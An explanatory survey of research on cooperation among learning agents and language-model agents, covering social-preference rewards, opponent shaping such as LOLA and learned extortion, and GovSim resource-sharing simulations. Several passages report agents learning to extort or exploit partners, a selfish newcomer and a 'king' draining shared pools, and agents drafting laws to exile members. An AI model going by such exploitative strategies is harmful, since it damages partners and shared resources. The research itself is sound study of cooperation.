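In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning. Envious agents fine those who are ahead, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a fine comes just when an agent is taking too much, so it teaches restraint directly. But each fine destroys 51 points, and the group lost a large part of its harvest that way.

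Both terms work by turning a distant consequence into an immediate one. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that inequity aversion needs carefully tuned weights and failed to produce cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma. A method in which agents learn to reward each other for good behaviour worked with the original payoffs but failed when the researchers rescaled them, although the dilemma was the same. Their own method kept agents cooperating at both scales. During training, it shifts reward from an agent that does well to a neighbour that does badly, in proportion to the gap between them. The method protects a victim of defection only if the defector accepts the deduction.

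### Combining altruism with fairness

Inequity aversion concerns only the gaps between agents, so two agents with nothing satisfy it perfectly. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents on a formula that also rises with the partner's reward:

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

In this formula, α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. The formula uses the rewards each agent collects over the rest of the game, so an agent that cleans gets credit for apples that have not yet grown.

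In Cleanup the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The effect of ρ is easiest to see with 20 points to divide:

| Own points, partner's points | Altruism alone (ρ = 1) | With fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 20 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 20, 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

A purely altruistic agent with these weights would give its partner everything rather than share. The fairness term makes the even split the best of the three options.

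Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of all attempts to clean failed. With the combined preference, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion and none with selfish learners. Pairs with the combined preference earned about 310 points per game, while inequity-averse pairs earned 140 and selfish pairs 120. When both agents were trained on their average reward, one cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs.

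In Harvest, cooperation eroded during training among selfish and inequity-averse pairs. Both quickly learned to collect apples, and their joint harvest rose to a peak, then fell well below it as the agents learned to strip the map. Pairs with the combined preference improved more slowly but kept improving to the end. They finished with about 720 points per game, against 490 for selfish pairs and 430 for inequity-averse ones. These figures come from a single random seed per method, so they are weaker evidence than the ten runs in Cleanup.

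### Doing without other agents' rewards

All these preferences require each agent to know what the others are earning. A simulation can supply that information, but a purchasing agent cannot see how much another firm values a shipment. Two papers from 2026 replace the others' actual earnings with an estimate based on the agent's own experience.

Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did. The agent then applied the same prediction to what it saw happening to others. If eating an apple earned it 1 point, it credited any agent that ate an apple with 1 point. The researchers fed these estimates into the formulas for inequity aversion and for simple benevolence, which rewards an agent when others do well. In one version they also added a look-ahead, an estimate of what each agent's position would be worth in future. Five agents trained for 5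 million steps in Cleanup, with eight runs per method:

| Training reward | Group's points per game | Worst-off agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The estimates beat the true rewards only with the look-ahead, which roughly doubled the group's points. Without it, an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. A strong guilt penalty then stops agents from eating at all. The benevolent group produced the most, but it split into eaters and cleaners, and its two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning. A group can thus have a high total while some of its members get nothing.

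The method did less well elsewhere. When agents could see only the part of the map around them, the same inequity-averse learners earned nothing in Cleanup. The look-ahead caused this failure, since agents with true rewards also earned nothing when it was added. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, selfish learners earned 211 points, the best learners with estimated rewards earned 416, and the best with true rewards earned 744. Inequity aversion with true rewards averaged −1,935 points there, a loss that only fines could produce, although the same term had greatly improved results in a different version of Harvest in 2018.

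Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, worked with two agents. Each learns a function Q that estimates the long-run reward from a pair of actions, its own and its partner's. It also learns to predict how the partner will respond to each action. To choose cooperatively, it maximises

Q(own action, partner's response) + α × Q(partner's response, own action).

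The second term is the agent's own estimate of what it would earn in its partner's place. Pairs of these agents soon reached full cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and maintained it for the rest of training, even when the two agents had different payoffs.

### Further training and selfish partners

In these experiments, the designer wrote the social preference into the training reward as a formula. Training cannot remove the formula, but it can change the behaviour it produces. Mohamed and colleagues trained some agents for 14 million steps in Harvest, twice as long as in their other runs with a restricted view. Most of the learners using estimates stayed near the level they had reached halfway, but the agents in one inequity-averse setting collapsed into fining each other.

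A harder test would be to remove the formula and keep training each agent on its own reward. None of the studies by Hughes, Wei, Mohamed, Morri and their respective colleagues reports this test. There is reason to expect cooperation to erode, because the agents would then face the same incentives that lead selfish learners to defect. A firm would make this change if it retrained a cooperative purchasing agent only on the firm's own profits.

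Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" by selfish partners, because guilt worked only when most of the group shared it. A single envious agent could restrain four selfish ones in Harvest, but only by imposing fines. Wei and colleagues gave both agents the same preference and left mixed groups to later work, and Mohamed and colleagues gave every agent in a run the same kind of preference. Wei and colleagues also noticed that their agents tended not to punish free riders.

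To test exploitation, Morri and colleagues paired their cooperative agent with an ordinary selfish learner in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The cooperative agent averaged 0.7 points a round and its partner 3.7. Their total of 4.4 was more than double the 2 points that two selfish learners earned together, but the cooperative agent earned less than the 1 point it would have received under mutual defection.

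The researchers then gave the agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the role-swapped term where the cooperative policy adds it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation, much as tit for tat does. The selfish learner learned to cooperate when paired with this agent, and the two earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round. This worked even when both agents were learning at the same time. Unlike some other agents, the switching agent responds only to its partner's actions and does not model how the partner learns.

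Retaliation helped less in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where an agent can knock its partner out of play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted this about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other. Its selfish partner cleaned somewhat more, but couldn't clean while out of play. Their joint reward averaged 16, compared with 18 when the selfish partner played an agent that always cooperated and 14 for two selfish learners. Results varied so much between runs that this ranking is uncertain.

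Morri and colleagues limited the method to two players because only one other player could then be responsible for a defection. In a group of five, an agent that stopped cleaning to punish a free rider would also reduce the supply of apples for the three agents that had done nothing wrong.

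## Learning agents that influence each other's learning

In the experiments described so far, learners cooperated because designers had added a social preference to their reward or given them a second policy for retaliation. Selfish learners can also come to cooperate if their training accounts for their partner's learning. An agent that rewards its partner's cooperation affects what the partner will do after its next update. Researchers call the use of this influence "opponent shaping", even when the other agent is a trading partner.

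### Anticipating the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a training method, LOLA, that builds this influence into every update. An ordinary learner improves by gradient steps, which are small changes to its parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. In an ordinary step, the first agent adds this to θ₁:

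δ × ∇₁V₁

In a LOLA step, it adds a second term:

δ × ∇₁V₁ + δη × (∇₂V₁) · (∇₁∇₂V₂)

The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ denote how fast a quantity changes as θ₁ or θ₂ changes. The size of the agent's own step is δ, and the size of the step it expects its partner to take is η. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ is what the first agent would gain from a change in its partner's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much the first agent can redirect its partner's learning by changing its own parameters.

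A simple case shows why the second term produces reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates in a random half of the rounds of a long game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first agent cooperates with probability 0.5 + r/2 after the partner cooperates and 0.5 − r/2 after the partner defects. At r = 0 the first agent ignores the partner's behaviour, and at r = 1 it copies the partner's last move, as tit for tat does.

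Changing r has no effect on the first agent's current score, because it cooperates half the time regardless. An ordinary learner therefore has no incentive to become more responsive. But r determines what the partner learns, because the slope of the partner's average score with respect to its own rate of cooperation is 3.5r − 1.5. At r = 0 the slope is negative, so the partner learns to defect. Once r exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), the slope is positive and the partner learns to cooperate. This benefits the first agent, which at r = 0 earns 3.5 points more on average when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects. Since the slope also increases with r, both factors in LOLA's second term are positive, and the term raises r.

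Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, so that mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gave −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended with an average of −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and learned tit for tat in 81 percent of cases. In a separate comparison, the researchers also paired one kind of learner with the other:

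| | Second agent learns ordinarily | Second agent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent learns ordinarily** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **First agent uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA earned more whichever method the partner used, so a selfish developer would choose it. A more elaborate version that assumed its partner was a LOLA learner brought no further gain. It averaged −1.17 against LOLA, which averaged −1.14.

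However, a LOLA learner needs a lot of information about its partner. It uses the partner's payoffs and either the partner's parameters or an estimate of them fitted to the partner's behaviour. Foerster and colleagues compared known and estimated parameters in the Coin Game, where two agents each own one colour of coin. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60 percent when they used estimates. Ordinary learners took both colours indiscriminately.

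The method also assumes that the partner takes ordinary gradient steps, which is false whenever two LOLA learners play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape its partner without having to adapt to the partner's shaping.

### How two extortioners learn to cooperate

Two LOLA learners cooperated even though each had an incorrect model of the other, which was puzzling. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced this cooperation to extortion, in which a player rewards its partner for cooperating but keeps most of the gain.

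Meulemans and colleagues train agents that assume no particular learning rule for their partners. Each agent plays a long series of games against the same partner, which may update between games, and trains on its total reward over the series. It can therefore discover by trial and error how its behaviour changes what the partner learns. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent learning-aware, and call a partner naive if it considers only the current game and treats everyone else as fixed.

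A learning-aware agent paired only with naive learners learned to extort them. A naive learner shifts towards whichever action earns it more reward, so the learning-aware agent made cooperation slightly more rewarding than defection. Even agents that started out always defecting learned to do this, and their final policies closely matched the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson.

The researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. Two extortioners with fixed strategies end up defecting permanently, but these two were still learning. An extortioner with a factor of 3 leaves its partner a quarter of whatever the pair earns above 2 points a round, so the partner can raise its own score only by raising the joint total, which means cooperating more. When two extortioners play each other, each is also the other's partner, so each learns to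 cooperate and stops extorting.

Agents need to train with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents to reach cooperation from ordinary starting points. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up entirely of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. These agents never saw a partner learn, so they couldn't learn how defecting would affect a partner's later behavior. When naive learners were added, an agent that always defected could do better by sometimes cooperating after a naive learner cooperated, because this taught the naive learner to cooperate more often. This incentive led the learning-aware agents from defection to extortion, and playing one another then led them from extortion to cooperation. Tit for tat was also unstable in the mixed group, because agents that started with it drifted to policies that shaped naive learners faster, though they still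 cooperated fully with one another.

The same two pressures explain how LOLA learners behave. A LOLA learner simulates its partner taking naive learning steps, starting from the partner's actual parameters. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which is another extortioner. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA learners simulate 20 steps, the simulated partner became an ordinary naive learner. Cooperation got worse, as the two agents tried to extort each other and scored poorly.

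The third part of this account, cooperation in mixed groups, has weaker support than the first. Meulemans and colleagues reproduced it with neural networks in a group where three-quarters of each agent's partners were naive. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method for *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because the original team had released no code. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original, but did not reproduce cooperation in the mixed group.

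### Cooperation from varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learned to cooperate without being divided into naive and learning-aware ones. The team, which includes several researchers from the 2024 paper, reasoned that one agent can fill both roles. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game can be extorted like a naive learner, and if training also changes its weights between games, it can learn to exploit the way others adapt.

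Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

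These fixed partners gave learning agents little direct incentive to cooperate. In a long game, always cooperating scores higher than always defecting against only about 7 percent of strategies drawn this way. The partners' variety made them useful for training, because no single way of playing worked well against all of them.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with a new method called predictive policy improvement. In the new method, the agent trains a network to predict how games unfold, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its choice slightly towards the action with the higher predicted reward. If the predicted reward for one action is 10 points higher, the odds of choosing it rise by about 10 percent. The agent plays 20,000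 games, retrains the network on all the games so far and repeats the process for 30 phases, so the small shifts accumulate.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds. They then removed one feature of the training at a time:

| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Varied partners, no labels | Cooperation |
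| Varied partners, identity revealed at the start | Mutual defection |
| Other learning agents only | Mutual defection |

In the second version, the agent received the exact probabilities of a fixed partner, or a marker showing that it faced another learner, so it no longer had to infer anything from the partner's behaviour. It could also follow one policy for fixed partners and another for learners, so adapting to fixed partners did not expose it to extortion by learners. More information about the partner therefore led to less cooperation. In the third version, the agents never met a range of partners, so they had no reason to learn to adapt within a game.

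### Testing the mechanism step by step

The failures of the two altered versions fit the extortion explanation but do not establish it. Weis and colleagues therefore tested each step separately, starting with the predictive method.

An agent was trained only against random fixed strategies and then tested on particular ones. Within a single game, it identified the strategy it faced and settled on the best reply. Its weights did not change during the game, so this was in-context learning.

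Next, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the points by exploiting how it adapted. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point that steady mutual cooperation would have given. With A2C, it averaged about 1.25.

Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Cooperation rose within each game, as each agent adapted to the pressure from the other, and from one game to the next, as training stored the change in their weights. Early in the full experiment with varied partners, learning agents also tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the game.

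This last step was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the full experiment, where the fixed partners may help sustain it by continuing to penalise an agent that stops adapting.

### Cooperation without benevolence

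Each agent in this experiment trained only on its own points, with no added dislike of inequality and no share in its partner's reward. The agents used A2C, an independent learning method of the kind that learned to defect in the apple-gathering games. A2C agents also learned to defect here when all their partners were learning agents, so the difference came from the range of partners and the need to identify them.

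The trained agents mostly defected when they recognised a fixed partner that did not reciprocate as tit for tat does. If trained in this way, the purchasing agents from the opening example might send each other sound parts for years and still send rejects to a small supplier whose simple software never retaliates. Their cooperation would depend on the partner's ability to respond rather than on a disposition to treat others well.

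The experiment was also small, with two players, two possible moves and a recurrent network with 128 units. In larger groups, mutual pressure is harder to aim at a single partner. Weis and colleagues treat the fixed length of 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game, which works for networks this small. But a more capable agent could count the rounds and defect near the end, and cooperation might then unravel from the last round backwards.

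Weis and colleagues did not test whether agents that had learned to cooperate would keep cooperating with learners from a different training run or with agents trained by another method. Companies' agents will often face such partners when they deal with another firm, because that firm chooses its own agents.

### Meeting learners trained in other ways

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on unfamiliar partners from a tournament of learning methods in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. Their own entry, DUOS, uses a learning rule found by automated trial and error. The rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and a record of play, not the inside information that LOLA requires.

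DUOS cooperated with other DUOS agents, including those from separate training runs, and averaged 2.93 points a round with them. Against a naive learner it averaged 3.96, while the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than it would have got from mutual defection. In the last rounds, the naive learner cooperated 92.9 percent of the time and DUOS 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed these games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation in the original games therefore depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour as it learned.

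Different shaping methods seldom cooperated with each other. The tournament had eight entries besides naive learning, and in 26 of their 28 pairings the two agents averaged less than 2.25 points each, the score they would have got by tossing coins. The best pair, DUOS and a version of LOLA, averaged 2.67. These results show that how well a method cooperates with copies of itself is a poor guide to how well it cooperates with other methods. However, the scores include early matches, when some agents were still learning from scratch, and several of the methods had trained only against naive learners, so the tournament does not test agents that first learned to cooperate in a varied population.

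A fixed agent can sometimes teach a new partner to cooperate. Morri and colleagues' retaliating agent could do this with selfish learners even when frozen after its own training. But that agent was designed to retaliate, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents had to discover any such response through training.

### Shaping in language models

Weis and colleagues suggest that their route to cooperation could extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and have trained on a wide range of human behaviour. But in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning made such models less cooperative despite this broad training. They used three two-player games, including a prisoner's dilemma with its moves renamed A and B to make it harder for models to recognise. Several open models started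 with cooperative tendencies, but training each agent on its own reward made them greedy in all three games. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that had not had this training. Whether varied partners during reinforcement learning would have prevented the decline remains an open question.

LOLA is impractical for models of this size, because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It uses an action's "advantage", the amount by which the action's long-run reward exceeds what the agent expected. In ordinary training, an agent repeats actions that have a high advantage for itself. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage, A₁, with

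A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term and γ is the discount on future rewards. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done worse, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The formula thus builds reciprocity into the update. The training process needs to know both agents' rewards, but the finished model does not.

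Language models can also influence each other's learning without access to their partners' rewards or parameters, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). In some games, an agent used this influence to exploit its partner. In others, including a modified prisoner's dilemma, the influence helped both agents coordinate.

Piche and colleagues also trained a new, selfish learner against a fixed model that had already trained with Advantage Alignment. The learner failed to exploit the fixed model and moved towards cooperation.

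## Language-model agents managing a shared fishery

Piche and colleagues changed how their models learned so that the models would reciprocate, but a firm can also deploy a language model without further training and steer it only with a prompt. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether groups of such agents could share a resource. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents, usually all running on the same model, fish in one lake. As in the Harvest game, cooperating means leaving enough of the resource for it to regrow, but these agents read the rules in advance and can talk to each other.

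The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each of the five agents privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation then announces all the catches, and the agents discuss them in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers. A run lasts twelve months, but the agents' instructions mention only "many months".

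### Ten tons each

From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons every month, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. That makes ten tons each. The table gives the stock at the start of each month if the agents never adjust their catches:

| Month | All take 10 tons | One takes 12, four take 10 | All take 12 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 88 | 40 |
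| 4 | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent catches twelve tons a month, the group tries to take 60 tons in month three, but only 40 remain, so it empties the lake. Even if just one agent takes two extra tons a month, the fishery collapses in month five. The shortfall doubles each month because the missing fish would have reproduced, and further overfishing adds to it.

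Self-interest alone can lead an agent to limit its catch here, because the instructions tell each one to maximise its own long-run income, at $1,000 a ton. If the other four take ten tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60 at once and wipe out the fish, but it would earn the same from six months of restraint and twice as much from twelve. A selfish agent will therefore hold back if it can work this out and expects the others to hold back too. Goodwill matters near a known end, when an agent can earn more by taking everything left.

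### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each of fifteen models five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 percent). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Every other model averaged less than two months. Many groups emptied the resource in the first month, before their members had talked to each other.

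Survival depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4 Turbo survived all five runs at the lake and none on the pasture, while Claude 3 Opus survived four of five on the pasture and none at the river. A model that was generally disposed to conserve, or that had a firm grasp of the arithmetic, would not produce that pattern. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake was easier because it involves only fish, whereas the pasture requires reasoning about both sheep and grass.

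GPT-4o's agents also kept the fishery from collapsing in every run, but partly by fishing too cautiously. They caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120.

### Miscalculation or ill will

Several of GovSim's follow-up tests point to miscalculation. In one, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own. The models' scores on 150 such problems accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long their groups survived, yet no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. More capable models may be better at many things, so the correlation does not prove that better arithmetic made the groups last longer.

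Discussion partly compensated for this weakness. When the researchers removed discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22 percent. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Only one of the five agents had to work out the sustainable limit for all of them to use it. More than half of the messages were negotiation and most of the rest shared information, while excuses and punishment together made up about 1 percent.

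Another experiment used universalization, which means judging whether an action is moral by asking "what if everybody did that?" The researchers added a line to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B went from failing every run to surviving every run, and GPT-4o's average catch rose to 117 tons per agent.

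But the added line also included the sustainable limit for the current month, already calculated. The agents may have responded to the number rather than the moral idea. GPT-4o's larger catches fit that reading, since a purely moral appeal would be unlikely to make an agent fish more. Testing a prompt that includes the question but not the number would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiments. The retested models passed or failed as they had in 2024, and a newer open model, DeepSeek-V3, survived every run. Without the universalization line, GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, but with it, each agent took exactly ten tons a month for the whole year.

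Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which trash builds up in a shared house and the agents must spend time and money removing it. The mathematical structure was the same as the fishery's, yet most models that had failed at the lake now succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. Poor arithmetic alone can't explain this difference. The models may have learned from human writing that housemates share chores. They may also tend to do a lot of whatever task they are given, which would lead them to overfish the lake but clean the house.

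Agents can also fail because they can't predict one another. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents played GovSim without discussion. Under one method, each agent predicted what the others would do and chose its best response. Under the other, each agent worked out a fair division from the shared situation and took only its share. The second method raised the total catch from 207 to 400 with the same models and goals.

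### A greedy newcomer

To test how robust an established norm was, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months and then added a fifth. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months and was prompted to maximise its own profit without regard for the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 units. Each condition had fifteen runs, so the drop in survival is a difference of three runs and its size is uncertain.

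In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less. In one, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others objected. They could not fine or exclude it, so they could only persuade it or lower their own catches.

Weak models can do similar damage without any selfish instruction. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which had managed the lake perfectly, with GPT-4o-mini, which had not:

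| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |

When the lake survived the first month, the GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches after talking to each other. In one conversation, an agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to a limit of ten tons each, but that limit would not have saved the lake. If the other four had each caught ten tons, the first month's total was 60 tons, which left 80 for the next month. At ten tons each, the stock would then fall to 60, then to 20, and run out in month four. To refill the lake, all five agents would first have to drop to six tons each for a month.

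The DeepSeek-V3 agents cut their catches below the usual limit when the stock was low. A group of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, about as long as a group that restored the ten-ton limit and kept to it. A group can therefore restore goodwill among its members and still deplete the fishery.

### Newer models and unequal power

Newer models have done well in some commons games, though small rule changes can undo their success. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool that doubled each round. When all agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and even GPT-4o-mini survived all five of their runs. The temptation to take more was weak, however, because each agent also received a share of whatever remained. An agent earned 1 point for taking one more unit and 0.75 for leaving it.

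Borah then made one agent a "king" that chose last, saw the others' choices and could take everything left. GPT-5 groups failed in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average, while o3 groups survived two of five runs and GPT-4o groups survived all five. GPT-5 had succeeded when the last mover faced the same cap as everyone else, so it could evidently handle the doubling rule. These failures more likely came from how the agents used or feared the king's power. In the surviving runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a strategic player would when there were no later rounds to cooperate for.

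Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran GovSim with eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven tons of fish a month to live, and an agent without enough catch or savings was out permanently. Although the full lake could supply 50 tons a month and the group needed only 35, every agent survived all twelve rounds in only 52.5 percent of runs. The need for food makes this a different test from the 2024 one.

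### Leaders and self-made laws

Better rules might help agents that would otherwise overfish. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Four candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, each proposed a fishing policy, and the group voted. The winning policy was advisory. Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 percent longer than leaderless groups and caught 55.4 percent more fish in total.

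Elections helped mainly by protecting groups from bad leaders. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents lasted 4.5 of a possible six rounds with elected leaders, 1.9 with no leader, and 1.1 with a permanent competitive leader. They lasted longest, 5.8 rounds, with a permanent leader whose prompt told it to value the group's reward. Voters usually chose candidates who put the group first, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

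Rehm let agents write binding laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. When fish were plentiful, the laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, the laws raised that share only from zero to 2.5 percent.

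The agents knew that exiling a member would help, and they often drafted laws to do it, but they passed only 1.6 percent of those whose preview named the victim. Rehm also put one such law to repeated votes, changing only its presentation. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed and 55 percent when the removal lay in the future. In most models, agents were also less willing to approve their own bill when it turned out to exile them rather than a peer. Both self-interest and reluctance to harm a named peer made the agents less likely to pass a rule that would have saved the other four.

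When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, it avoided starvation in 27.5 percent of runs, nearly always by sharing the money and keeping all five members rather than exiling any.

A similar reluctance appears in *Internal vs. External* (2026), which compared rules that agents agreed among themselves with rules that an outside program optimised. The program produced a rule that agents should spend their own tokens to punish low contributors. One group of agents instead adopted a minimum contribution that the system would supposedly enforce "automatically", but the simulation had no way to enforce it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) proposes another remedy, in which agents carry a reputation from their past conduct into later interactions.

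### Giving a fair share whatever the risk

Better reasoning helps agents cooperate in the fishery because restraint benefits them, but it may make them less cooperative in games that reward free riding. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cites work by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 contributed far less to a common fund than some ordinary language models.

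Researchers can use a collective-risk game to vary whether cooperation benefits the players. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

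If the agents split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 a round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, so it expects 40(1 − p). The group should therefore meet the target when p is above one half and contribute nothing when p is below it. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, an agent that contributes its equal share ends with 20 units, while it would expect 36 if nobody contributed.

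Huynh and colleagues tested five current commercial models from different companies. Four contributed roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when giving could not benefit anyone. The original prompt contained a hint at an equal split and the statement that the group "must" reach its target, but neutral wording did not change the pattern. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the fair share at high risk.

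These agents seem to have followed a habit of fair division. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which plan would earn more and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet they kept contributing the same amounts, so an inability to calculate does not explain their failure. Concern for the group does not explain it either, because at low risk everyone would have been better off if they had all given nothing. At high risk, the same habit makes them look like skilled cooperators.

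When five scripted partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and the sensible choice was to give nothing, but no model did so consistently. Groups that split the target exactly had no margin for error. If one agent skipped the last round, the pool ended at 118 and the group faced the catastrophe. Groups that had contributed more than needed could still reach the target after a missed contribution.

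An agent that gives less than the others in its group always earns more than they do, so selection by copying the top earner within a single group of six favoured the smallest contributor and lowered the group's success. In a population of thirty that formed groups at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk.

### Human groups and AI groups

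People respond more to the stakes. Huynh and colleagues note that human groups in earlier experiments with this game reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

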